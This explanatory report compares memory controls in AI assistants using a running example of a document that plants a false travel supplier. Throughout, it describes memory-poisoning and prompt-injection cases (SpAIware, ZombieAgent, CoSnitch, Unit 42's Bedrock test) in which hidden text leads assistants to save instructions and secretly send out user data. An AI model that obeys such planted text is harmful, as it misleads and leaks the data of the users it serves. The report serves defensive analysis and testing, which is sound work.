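ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot all let users delete at least some of their memories. None of the four companies documents a general rule that stops the assistant from saving memories after it has read untrusted content, so the employee with the travel document would depend mainly on noticing the supplier afterwards.

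The table covers personal accounts and is based on company help pages from the dates shown. "Not documented" means those pages do not describe the control, although the product may still have it.

| Product | What triggers a save | Notice or prior approval | View and edit | Source shown | Protection after reading untrusted content | History or undo | Import from another assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
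| ChatGPT (October 2026) | A request, or ChatGPT's own choice | Not documented | Correct or delete items in a summary or list | Chats, files, emails and saved memories, possibly incomplete | Not documented; Lockdown Mode does not change memory | Version history for saved memories on some plans | Not documented |
| Claude (November 2026) | A request, or Claude's own choice | Notice for sensitive topics | Read, edit or delete each topic | Links to chats found by search; not documented for topics | Not documented | Not documented | Pasted text, which Claude splits into entries |
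| Gemini (March to August 2026) | A request or manual entry; also learns from past chats by default | Not documented | Edit or delete saved info; delete chats to remove what Gemini learned from them | A label for saved info, occasionally wrong | Not documented | Not documented | Pasted memories or uploaded chats |
| Copilot (October 2026) | Copilot's own choice of key details | "Memory updated" notice, possibly only for work accounts | View and delete; editing not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

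### ChatGPT's sources and version history

Suppose ChatGPT remembers the supplier after summarising the travel document. When the employee later asks for travel firms, the Sources list may link to the chat containing that summary.

The list may instead show a saved memory, possibly just the sentence about the supplier. When OpenAI introduced the feature in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it explained that memories were not linked to specific conversations. OpenAI now advises users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, but the employee still has to work out which chat that was. Deletions can also take time to apply, so the employee should check again later.

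Version history could help if the employee knows roughly when the trouble began. OpenAI lists it as a control for saved memories, available only on some plans and platforms. According to a late-2025 copy of the company's *Memory FAQ* on an unofficial mirror, users could open "view history" and restore an earlier version of their memories by date.

Restoring the version from 2 March would have the usual drawbacks of a rollback and would not remove the travel chat. OpenAI also does not explain whether restoring an old version brings back memories the user has since deleted. Lin and colleagues propose a rollback requirement that would forbid bringing them back.

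The help page describes version history for the older list of saved memories but not for the newer memory summary, which ChatGPT keeps revising. Users can correct the summary, but they may have no earlier version to compare it with.

### What Lockdown Mode does to memory

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. It restricts ChatGPT's external connections, mainly to stop an injected instruction from sending private information to an attacker. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages and cannot use deep research or agent mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes these restrictions as deterministic, meaning they do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

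OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, in a version from December 2026, states that the mode leaves memory unchanged and warns that hostile text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect answers. The employee could turn on Lockdown Mode, upload the travel document and still end up with the supplier in memory.

The mode might stop a payment. On personal accounts, it blocks actions in connected apps that conflict with its protections, and shopping agents are unavailable. But the employee can turn it off for a single chat, and OpenAI describes nothing that would keep the remembered supplier out of that chat. The block on outgoing tools that Das and colleagues tested would still restrict such a chat.

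Lockdown Mode is therefore a reasonable choice for someone worried about data theft, but an unpersonalised temporary chat is better for keeping the travel document out of memory.

### Claude's topics and notices

Claude could add the supplier to a topic as soon as the employee asks for the summary. The employee can delete it from the topic, but Anthropic does not describe a label that shows which chat or document a topic came from.

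Claude can notify users when it saves a memory, depending on the subject. Anthropic says that if a user has allowed sensitive topics in memory, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves something about health, religion or a similar subject. A travel supplier would not trigger the notice, so Claude could save that doubtful entry without telling the user. The employee's need for step-free access might trigger it, because it can reveal a health condition. By default, though, Claude might not save that need at all, even though it is useful to remember.

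Anthropic already applies something close to a write block in one case, its Personal Finance feature. Once Claude has used a person's linked accounts, it is designed to save nothing from that chat and to leave the chat out of later searches. This covers both places where information could survive, the saved topics and the transcript. The rule is triggered by private financial data rather than untrusted text, but a similar rule could apply after Claude opens an outside document. It would reduce usefulness as much as any other session-wide write block.

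### What changed when topics replaced Claude's summary

Users of Claude's older memory could read its summary, correct it and add instructions. Anthropic described the summary as tied to the underlying conversations, so deleting a chat removed its information from the summary within a day. Anthropic did not mention sources for individual sentences in the summary.

Topics make it easier for the employee to find and correct a single subject, but deleting the travel chat no longer removes the supplier from memory. Someone who remembers the old behaviour could easily delete the chat and assume the supplier is gone too. By November 2026, only a few organisations still had the older summary.

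The move between the two systems created another way for a statement to lose its origin. In August 2026, Anthropic let users export their old memory and paste it back if Claude seemed to have forgotten something. If the summary mentioned the supplier, pasting it would put that mention in the employee's own message, and a control that accepts whatever the user types would treat it as information from the employee.

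### Importing memories into Claude and Gemini

Memory import creates the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, in a version from December 2026, describes the process:

1. Claude provides a prompt that asks the other assistant to list everything it remembers.
2. The user runs the prompt there and copies the result.
3. The user pastes the text into Claude.
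4. Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries, which the user can then review.

With the suggested prompt, the user asks for the date of each memory, if available, and for their own words where possible, but not for where each memory came from. A line saved from the travel document could therefore appear beside things the employee said, and Claude could reword it again during extraction.

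The employee can edit the list before pasting it, which is safer than reviewing it afterwards because a deleted line never enters Claude's memory. They can also change the prompt to request a source for each item, but that would help only if the other assistant has a reliable record of sources.

Importing memories may also keep the wrong entry. Anthropic warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, so it might keep an approved travel supplier but drop a user's need for step-free access.

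Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, in an April 2026 version, describes two ways to import into Gemini: pasting a list of memories, as in Claude, or uploading a complete chat history. In both products, the weakness of a pasted list is that it contains conclusions without the conversations behind them.

An uploaded chat history preserves more of the evidence. The employee could open the old travel chat in Gemini and see that the supplier first appeared in a summary of a document. Gemini marks imported chats with an icon, and the user can delete them one at a time or remove a whole import. The user can therefore undo a bad import without deleting later chats.

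The drawback is the amount of text imported. Users can make five uploads a day, each up to 5 GB. A few years of conversations may include hundreds of web pages and documents that nobody intends to check. Google says that uploading a history again adds new conversations and overwrites the earlier copies. It does not say whether this restores imported chats that the user has deleted, so an employee who deleted the travel chat should look for it after another upload.

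Google did not offer these imports in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, or to people with work, school or supervised accounts.

### Saved info and past chats in Gemini

Gemini separates the instructions and facts that a user asks it to save from what it learns from past chats. The employee asked only for a summary, so the supplier would more likely influence Gemini through the past chat, and there may be no saved entry to correct. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini remembers to delete every chat that contains it.

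If hostile text causes an explicit save, as in Rehberger's demonstration, the supplier would appear in the list of saved info, where the employee can edit or delete it. Gemini displayed a notice during the demonstration, but Google's help page from August 2026 does not describe one. The page says Gemini refuses to save information that appears to break Google's terms of service, but a line naming an approved travel firm would not break them.

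Google's *Personal Intelligence* promises only that Gemini will "try to" reference or explain the information it used from connected sources. The user can ask for more if it does not.

MemoryPlugin, which sells a competing memory product, reports in its July 2026 article *How Gemini Remembers You (and When It Won't)* that Gemini's memory works only on adults' personal accounts and requires "Keep activity". It says the feature is unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria. If so, an employee who opened the document in a company Google account would have no Gemini memory to clean up.

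### Saved memories in Copilot

The consumer version of Copilot picks out key details and preferences from conversations. The employee could find the memory about the supplier under "Manage" in the personalisation settings and delete it. Microsoft's help page from October 2026 describes deleting one memory or all of them, but not editing a memory's text. Turning off saved memories does not delete those already stored.

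This is awkward if one entry combines the supplier with other travel preferences. According to a June 2026 Microsoft page, Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated details. The page refers to a Microsoft 365 account, so it may not describe the consumer product. If consumer Copilot also merges entries, the employee may have to delete the whole entry and tell Copilot about step-free access again.

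A bad memory could also have effects outside the chat. If the user allows personalised advertising, Microsoft may use saved memories to choose advertisements in Copilot. A separate setting lets Microsoft use conversations to personalise what people see in Bing, Edge and MSN. An employee who has discussed the planted supplier at length might see related content there, even after deleting the memory.

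### SpAIware and later attacks on ChatGPT

Rehberger's *SpAIware*, published in September 2024, is the best-known attack on ChatGPT's memory. Hostile content on a web page led ChatGPT to save an instruction to its memory. In later conversations, that instruction caused the macOS app to send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to a server Rehberger controlled.

He had reported the memory problem to OpenAI in May 2024, and the company closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. After he demonstrated the continuing data leak, OpenAI changed the macOS app to block the route the data took. The web version already had a protection against it.

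The fix did not stop untrusted content from causing a memory write. This matters for the travel document because a false supplier does its damage in ChatGPT's answers, without a hidden connection to an attacker's server. Lockdown Mode extends the same approach by restricting more of the ways data can leave.

Researchers later found new routes into memory. In November 2025 the security company Tenable described seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which OpenAI had already fixed. One used text on a web page to plant a memory that leaked private information in later chats. In January 2026 another security company, Radware, described ZombieAgent, an attack in which a shared file planted instructions in memory for use in later conversations. OpenAI had fixed the reported flaws in December 2025.

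These cases cast doubt on whether blocking known leaks is enough, but they do not measure ChatGPT's current risk. OpenAI replaced much of its memory system in June 2026, and a method that added a sentence to the older memory list may work differently when a background process writes the summary.

### What Varonis found in Copilot

The clearest recent evidence about a consumer product concerns Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three weaknesses that researchers at the security company found in Copilot Personal:

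- A prepared link could make Copilot run a prompt as soon as the page loaded, without waiting for the user to send it.
- That prompt could collect information from connected apps, such as Gmail, and send it to an outside server.
- A web page could write an attacker's text to persistent memory when the user asked Copilot for a summary.

The third weakness closely matches the travel example. Copilot summarized an ordinary-looking page as the user asked, but text hidden in the page also led it to save an instruction. In another demonstration, the researchers used memory to tell Copilot that a known software vulnerability posed no risk.

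The saved text was tied to the user's account, so changing a password or signing in on another device did not remove it. Varonis also says the only trace was in Copilot's memory settings, which few people check.

The demonstration establishes that a summary request could change memory, but Varonis does not report the number of attempts or the success rate. Its account of the internal steps also needs some caution. The researchers could see the page, the summary and the new memory, but as outsiders they probably could not observe the internal memory call they describe. They learned about the automatic prompts partly by questioning Copilot about its own design. A model's description of its own software is not generally reliable, although their working link confirmed this particular answer.

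A session-wide block on memory writes would probably have stopped the save from the web page, but it might not have stopped one requested by a link that fills in a prompt. For such links, the product should at least wait for the user to read and send the prompt.

Varonis reported the weaknesses to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft issued patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside its tests. According to United Nations University, Microsoft disclosed the flaw the same day, listed as CVE-2026-24301 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

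In February 2026, between the report and the patches, Microsoft published a list of its protections against this kind of attack, including filtering known injection patterns and separating the user's instructions from outside content. Microsoft listed them for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services, so the Varonis result does not show that they failed, only why a general statement about content separation is weak evidence about a particular consumer app.

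Varonis does not explain how the patches changed memory, or whether they removed text that was already there. People who used Copilot before 18 August should therefore check their saved memories, even if they have updated the app.

### Missing, hard to find or undisclosed

The companies acknowledge that some controls are missing. Lockdown Mode does not restrict memory, ChatGPT's summary does not include everything ChatGPT may use, and deleting a Claude chat does not delete the topics saved from it. Users can delete both the Claude chat and its saved topics, but only OpenAI can provide a complete list of what ChatGPT remembers.

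Other controls exist, but many people will not have them switched on or know where to look. Lockdown Mode is off by default. The availability of ChatGPT's version history depends on the plan and platform. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that learning from past chats stays on by default even if the user answers "Not now" to Personal Intelligence. A user could reasonably take that answer as a refusal of all personalisation. These problems should be easier to fix than adding a missing control, because the company mainly has to change a default or put the setting where people will see it.

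The largest uncertainty is what each assistant does between reading a document and deciding what to save. Anthropic says it applies safeguards to memory and evaluates them, but its help page gives no results. OpenAI describes several layers of protection against prompt injection but does not say which apply to memory writes. Pulipaka and colleagues tested setups modelled on commercial products, and the products themselves may have additional checks. A user therefore cannot tell whether an assistant ignored the supplier because of a firm rule or because the model happened not to save it that time.

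Outside researchers could test this without attacking anyone. They could name a harmless, invented supplier in a document, ask each assistant to summarize it, and mention a need for step-free access in the same chat. They would then check the memory list and ask about the supplier and the access need in a new chat. They would also need a comparison in which the assistant never opened the document.

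If the assistant normally remembers step-free access but saves neither item after opening the document, it may be using a write block. If it saves only step-free access, it may be distinguishing the user's words from the document's. It could also be leaving out the supplier as unimportant, so the researchers should run another comparison in which the user types the supplier's name.

A few successful runs would not be enough. If the supplier never enters memory in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the true save rate is

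1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The limit is about 14% after 20 attempts, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. These limits apply only to the document tested, and an attacker could keep rewriting it until a save succeeds. The researchers should also record the date, plan and app version. Anthropic changed several of Claude's memory rules between August and November 2026, so a result from the summer might not describe the product in use by the end of the year.

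## What controls do workplace and coding assistants ship?

Workplace and coding assistants give companies more control over memory than consumer products do, but most have no documented rule against saving what they read in outside documents. OpenClaw comes closest to having one, because it keeps text from untrusted sources out of its long-term memory.

Administrators can often switch memory off for a whole company, and sometimes add instructions that employees cannot remove. But colleagues may share the assistant's memory, so one bad entry can affect all of them. Coding assistants keep instructions in files next to the code. Because these assistants can also run commands, a false entry that would only slant a chat assistant's advice could lead them to change the company's software.

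The information in the table comes from the makers' documentation, except for Amazon Bedrock Agents, where it comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. "Not documented" means these sources do not describe the control.

| Product | Who may write | Administrator policy | Source recorded | Check before saving or use | Audit record | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
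| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot, on request or from chats, emails and meetings | On by default; can switch memory off but not limit what Copilot saves | Not documented for saved memories | Injection filter on saves; intent check on explicit saves | An event when memory changes | Not documented; storage of past versions in development in August 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Copilot; shared facts only while it works for someone with write access | Company must enable it; repository administrators can switch it off | Cited lines of code, or quotes from the user | Agent checks the cited code before use | List of current entries; change log not documented | Not documented; owners can delete entries |
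| Claude Code | Users and Claude | Company-wide instructions and enforced settings | Commit history for tracked files | Approval of external imports; none documented for Claude's notes | Optional log of which instruction files load | Through version control, for tracked files |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | A model that summarises each session | Developer enables memory and sets how long it lasts | Not documented | Optional Guardrails and input check | Logs of prompts, responses and memory use | Not documented |
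| OpenClaw (November 2026) | The user, the agent and a background process | Set by whoever runs it | Trust status; time and session of the latest tracked write | Excludes untrusted files and entries | Warnings about excluded files | Backup before an import replaces files; otherwise not documented |

### What Microsoft 365 Copilot checks before saving

An employee can ask Microsoft 365 Copilot to remember something. Copilot also asks whether to save information that seems important, according to Microsoft's help page. It also infers details from past chats. Microsoft (2025) announced another kind of memory, built from emails, chats and meetings, that is on by default for licensed users. An email from the fraudster might therefore put the supplier into memory, even if the employee never opens the travel document. Users can remove such a memory by deleting its source.

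In June 2026 Microsoft described two checks on new memories. The first uses classifiers to find prompt injections and remove them before Copilot saves anything. Like other content screens, these classifiers would probably miss a plain statement that the firm is approved.

The second check, Task Adherence, compares a tool call with what the user wanted. If the employee asked only for a summary and Copilot tries to save a supplier, the tool call does not match the request. This check should work better against the travel document, because the save is a mismatch whether the document prompts it with a plain statement or a command. A delayed attack would be harder to detect, since a routine "yes" from the employee could look like a request to save.

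Microsoft says Copilot "is designed to" run Task Adherence on every explicit memory write. It does not say this about details that Copilot infers in the background, where there may be no request to compare the save with. Copilot could therefore save a supplier mentioned in an old chat or an email without running this check.

Microsoft publishes no detection or false-alarm rate for either check, and no independent test of them appears to be available. Microsoft credits three outside researchers, Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror, with the reports behind its case study. Those reports are evidence of real weaknesses, but Microsoft does not say how its current checks perform against the same attacks. A company that uses Copilot could learn more by running the test on its own accounts with a harmless, invented supplier.

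### What administrators can and cannot set

Copilot's main memory control is a setting called Enhanced personalization. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, it is on by default, and an administrator can turn it off for the whole organisation or for particular users. Those users cannot turn memory back on, and Copilot stops using their saved memories but does not delete them. It deletes details inferred from chat history after 30 days.

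Administrators cannot limit the kind of information that Copilot remembers. A company that wants Copilot to learn employees' writing styles but never store a supplier's bank details must allow both or neither.

Microsoft's statements about retention conflict. The June post says that memory follows the same retention rules as email, chat and documents. But a May version of the administrator guidance says that those rules do not apply to memory, so a rule that deletes chats after three months leaves the memories in place. In August, Microsoft (2026) still listed retention for Copilot memory as in development, with release planned for September, so the June claim was probably premature.

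The planned feature would keep past versions of memory entries for investigations. If the employee had deleted the supplier entry, the security team could still read it. Microsoft does not describe the feature as a way to restore old versions.

The documents also disagree about auditing. The May guidance says that memory actions create no audit entries in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, while the June post describes the MemoryUpdated field, possibly because the guidance is older. An administrator can check by saving a test memory and searching for the event. This is worth doing because Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, did not generate some events that Microsoft had documented.

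According to both documents, investigators can search memories through eDiscovery. Copilot keeps memories in a hidden folder in the user's Exchange mailbox, under the same item type as the user's contacts, so a search returns both. Administrators can also export and delete memories, and they can search temporary chats the same way as ordinary ones. They cannot search an employee's custom instructions, which the employee has to export by hand.

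### Microsoft's five principles beside its product

Microsoft presents five design principles for safe memory as the direction it is heading in, so a gap in the right-hand column doesn't necessarily mean it has broken a promise.

| Principle | What Microsoft says is available | What is missing or undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Establish intent and provenance before saving | Injection filter; Task Adherence for explicit saves | A source label on each memory; an intent check on inferred memories |
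| Enforce boundaries outside the model | Separation between organisations; an administrator's off switch | How the software separates memory between agents |
| Treat retrieval as a risk decision | No specific control | A check for age, relevance or tampering before use |
| Give security teams visibility over the whole lifecycle | An event when memory changes; eDiscovery | A record of the reason, the source and refused attempts |
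| Keep users in control | A list of saved memories, deletion and an off switch | Direct editing of a saved memory |

The lack of a documented check at retrieval matters most for the supplier. If the line passes both checks in March, no check that Microsoft describes would examine it again before Copilot uses it in April. Copilot's answers include links to sources, which could help the employee notice. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Explains the Differences Between Copilot Memories* (2025) expresses doubt that people often check every link.

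### GitHub Copilot checks memories against the code

GitHub Copilot has the kind of retrieval check that Microsoft's third principle calls for. It stores two types of memory: facts about a repository (a project's shared code store), which are available to everyone who uses Copilot Memory there, and preferences, which apply only to the user they came from.

GitHub (2026) explains how the check works for repository facts:

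1. When Copilot saves a fact, it adds citations to the lines of code that support it.
2. At the start of a later session, the software puts the repository's most recent facts in the prompt.
3. Before using a fact, the agent opens the cited lines in the version of the code it is working on.
4. If the code contradicts the fact, or the lines no longer exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the fact is correct and useful, the agent can save it again, which renews its date.

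Suppose the company's booking software contains a list of approved suppliers, and an outsider proposes a change that adds the fraudster's firm. An employee with write access asks Copilot to review the change, and Copilot saves as a fact that the firm is an approved supplier. GitHub acknowledges that facts can come from proposed changes that nobody accepted. If the employee rejects the change, the firm will not be in the current code, so the check should stop Copilot from using the fact.

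If someone accepts the change, the citation is valid and the fact passes the check, even though purchasing never approved the firm. The check can show that a memory matches the code, but not that the code is right. It also does not cover preferences, for which Copilot uses its own judgment.

GitHub's documentation says Copilot uses only validated facts, but the earlier design post says the agent is prompted to validate them, so a model could skip the step or misread the code. GitHub does not describe any separate software that withholds unchecked facts.

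To test the check, GitHub planted false facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries, but it doesn't say how many cases it ran. Such attacks should be the easiest to catch. A harder test would plant a false fact along with code or a comment that appears to support it.

In GitHub's trials, developers accepted 83% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory off and 90% with it on. The difference was smaller for Copilot's code reviews, which received 75% positive feedback without memory and 77% with it.

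Copilot Memory has been on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers since March, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). In a company, an administrator has to enable it. Copilot deletes an entry after 28 days without use, though the period can restart whenever Copilot validates and uses the entry.

GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes an off switch for a single repository that stops Copilot from storing or reading facts there. The switch leaves existing facts in place, so an owner cleaning up a bad memory also needs to delete it. The permission prompt for saving now shows whether an entry will be private or visible to every contributor. This helps an employee judge the consequences of a mistake, but the prompt does not show where the information came from.

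### Claude Code's instructions and notes

Claude Code has two kinds of memory, both stored in plain text files. Users write instructions in CLAUDE.md files, and Claude writes its own notes about things such as build commands and the user's preferences. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* calls this note-taking auto memory, and it is on by default.

In Claude Code, an instruction file can apply to a whole company, one user, a shared project or one person's work on that project. Employees cannot exclude the company-wide file, but the model receives all these files as context and may not follow them. For example, Claude may change a supplier account even if the company-wide file forbids it. An administrator who needs a firm rule can use the managed settings to block access to the file that needs protection. The software enforces these settings regardless of what the model does.

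Developers can get similar enforcement by writing hooks, scripts that run at set points in Claude's work and can inspect each tool call and block it. But hostile content can also reach the hooks, as in the case Cisco found. Claude Code now runs a project's hooks only after the user has accepted a dialog about trusting that folder.

A developer who copies someone else's project also gets its CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads automatically and which may import other files. The first time Claude Code finds external imports in a project, it shows a list of the files for the developer to approve or refuse. If the developer refuses, the imports stay disabled. An approved file could still change later, so approving it once does not mean the developer has reviewed its later contents.

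Before it loads an instruction file, the software removes block-level HTML comments, which a reader would not see in a formatted page. Claude can still see them if it opens the file with its reading tool.

Claude's notes have fewer documented safeguards. Users see a message such as "Writing memory" when Claude updates the notes, and they can open, edit or delete the files with the `/memory` command. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe a source label for each note or a check on whether the note came from an outside document. A hook can log which instruction files Claude Code loads, when and why. This log would help an investigator trace a bad instruction.

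### Reviewing and undoing changes with version control

Version control software such as Git keeps a history of the changes people commit to a file. If a team keeps its shared CLAUDE.md in Git, a colleague can see the exact line someone wants to add and reject it before it reaches the rest of the team. If the line gets through, the team can reverse that one change and keep most later edits, which a rollback of the whole memory would discard.

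This works only for files that Git tracks. Claude's notes and the file of personal instructions are outside the project, on the user's computer. Anthropic advises users to exclude the local project file, CLAUDE.local.md, from version control. GitHub Copilot's memories are not part of the repository's files either, so reverting a code change does not delete a memory about it, although the citation check may then reject that memory.

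Claude Code reads instruction files from the disk, so a change to even a tracked file can affect the assistant before anyone has reviewed it. If Claude adds the supplier to CLAUDE.md on Monday, that line can influence Tuesday's session on the same computer while the change is still waiting for approval.

Reviewers may also approve a change without reading it, as people often do with permission prompts. One new line in an instruction file is easy to miss among hundreds of lines of code. A team should therefore require separate approval for changes to these files.

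If the employee commits a line that Claude took from the travel document, Git records the employee as the author, so the history can also show the wrong source. Reversing the change does not undo a command Claude has already run or remove a note Claude derived from the line.

Teams can bring Claude's notes under the same control by having Claude Code store them in a folder that Git tracks. Someone still has to commit the notes regularly and read the changes.

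### OpenClaw's untrusted files

OpenClaw also keeps its memory in plain text files, but it adds a rule based on origin. According to its *Memory overview*, OpenClaw records whether a memory file is trustworthy. It leaves untrusted files out of the context it loads automatically and logs a warning about each one.

A background process called dreaming moves useful material from daily notes into long-term memory. It accepts only items that came from the owner or that the agent derived, and untrusted text never reaches the model that consolidates them. An item must also meet thresholds for score, number of recalls and variety of queries. The process writes a summary to a separate file for people to review.

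The weak point is likely to be the agent's own summaries. If OpenClaw labels a summary of the travel document as untrusted, the supplier stays out of long-term memory. If it treats the summary as the agent's own work, the supplier could qualify for long-term memory. The same risk arises just before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, when it silently prompts the agent to save important information to the daily notes.

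Because exclusion applies to the whole file, one untrusted write to the main memory file could also stop the agent from automatically loading everything else in it, including the need for step-free access, until someone repairs the file. A diagnostic command shows the time and session of the latest tracked write, but not of every earlier one. If the employee edited the file after the agent saved the supplier, an investigator using this record may look at the employee's session instead of the one in which the agent saved the supplier.

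OpenClaw treats imports more cautiously than Claude or Gemini. It can copy memory files from Codex, Claude Code or Hermes, but keeps them in their own folders instead of merging them into the main file. The agent can still find the supplier by searching those folders.

Existing tests do not show how well these rules work. The MPBench study may have used a version of OpenClaw without them. Pulipaka and colleagues ran their agent tests in an OpenClaw environment, but they started with the false entries already in memory, so the tests bypassed any control on writing.

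### Unit 42's test of Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock Agents is a service for building agents, so the developer decides which protections to switch on. When a session ends, a model summarises it, and the service adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days and rewrite the prompt that produces them.

Unit 42 built a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read websites. The assistant used Amazon's Nova Premier model and the default prompts. Its memory was on, and Guardrails, Amazon's content filter, was off. Unit 42 then gave the assistant a link to a web page with hidden text, formatted so that the summarising model would treat part of it as instructions.

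The assistant's reply looked normal, but the hostile instructions went into the summary. When the user returned several days later to book another trip, the assistant completed the booking and secretly sent the details to the researchers' server. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected only the person who submitted the link.

This was a single demonstration with no reported success rate. Unit 42 stresses that it did not find a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon replied that developers can easily reduce the risk by enabling Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy. Unit 42 agrees that Guardrails and Bedrock's default pre-processing prompt can mitigate the attack, but it does not report testing the attack with either enabled.

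The pre-processing prompt may not stop this attack, because it checks whether the user's input is safe, and here the user supplied only a link. The hostile text arrived later, in the result of a tool call. Limiting the agent to an approved list of websites, which Unit 42 also recommends, would block the page without needing to recognise the attack.

Bedrock's invocation logs can record every prompt and response, and a trace records the agent's reasoning, tool calls and use of memory. With both, a security team investigating the incident could see the web page's content enter the summary and the summary influence the later booking.

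Unit 42 studied Bedrock AgentCore, another Amazon service for running agents. It warns that the permissions a starter toolkit creates automatically are a significant security risk, including to other agents' memory. Developers should replace them with permissions limited to the agent's own memory.

### Add-on scanners

A company that builds its own agent can put a separate scanner between the agent and its memory. Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool from OWASP, screens every read and write for passwords, personal data and signs of prompt injection, then applies the developer's policy. It also keeps hashes of values that should never change, such as a user's identity, so it can detect tampering. The hashes would not help with the supplier, because that entry is new and doesn't change a protected value.

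A release announcement in the project's discussion thread, *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, reports a detection rate of 94.2% on the AgentThreatBench benchmark with machine learning switched on. This is the project's own figure, and the announcement gives no matching false-alarm rate. A commenter in the thread argues that developers also need a defence against entries that get past the scanner.

Memgar, a competing scanner, uses the same threat categories. Its developers say it works with 17 agent frameworks, compared with four for OWASP's tool. They publish both detection and false-alarm rates, but these are also their own measurements. Neither tool appears to have been independently evaluated yet, so before using either one, a company should run it on a copy of its own memory and count the legitimate entries it would block.
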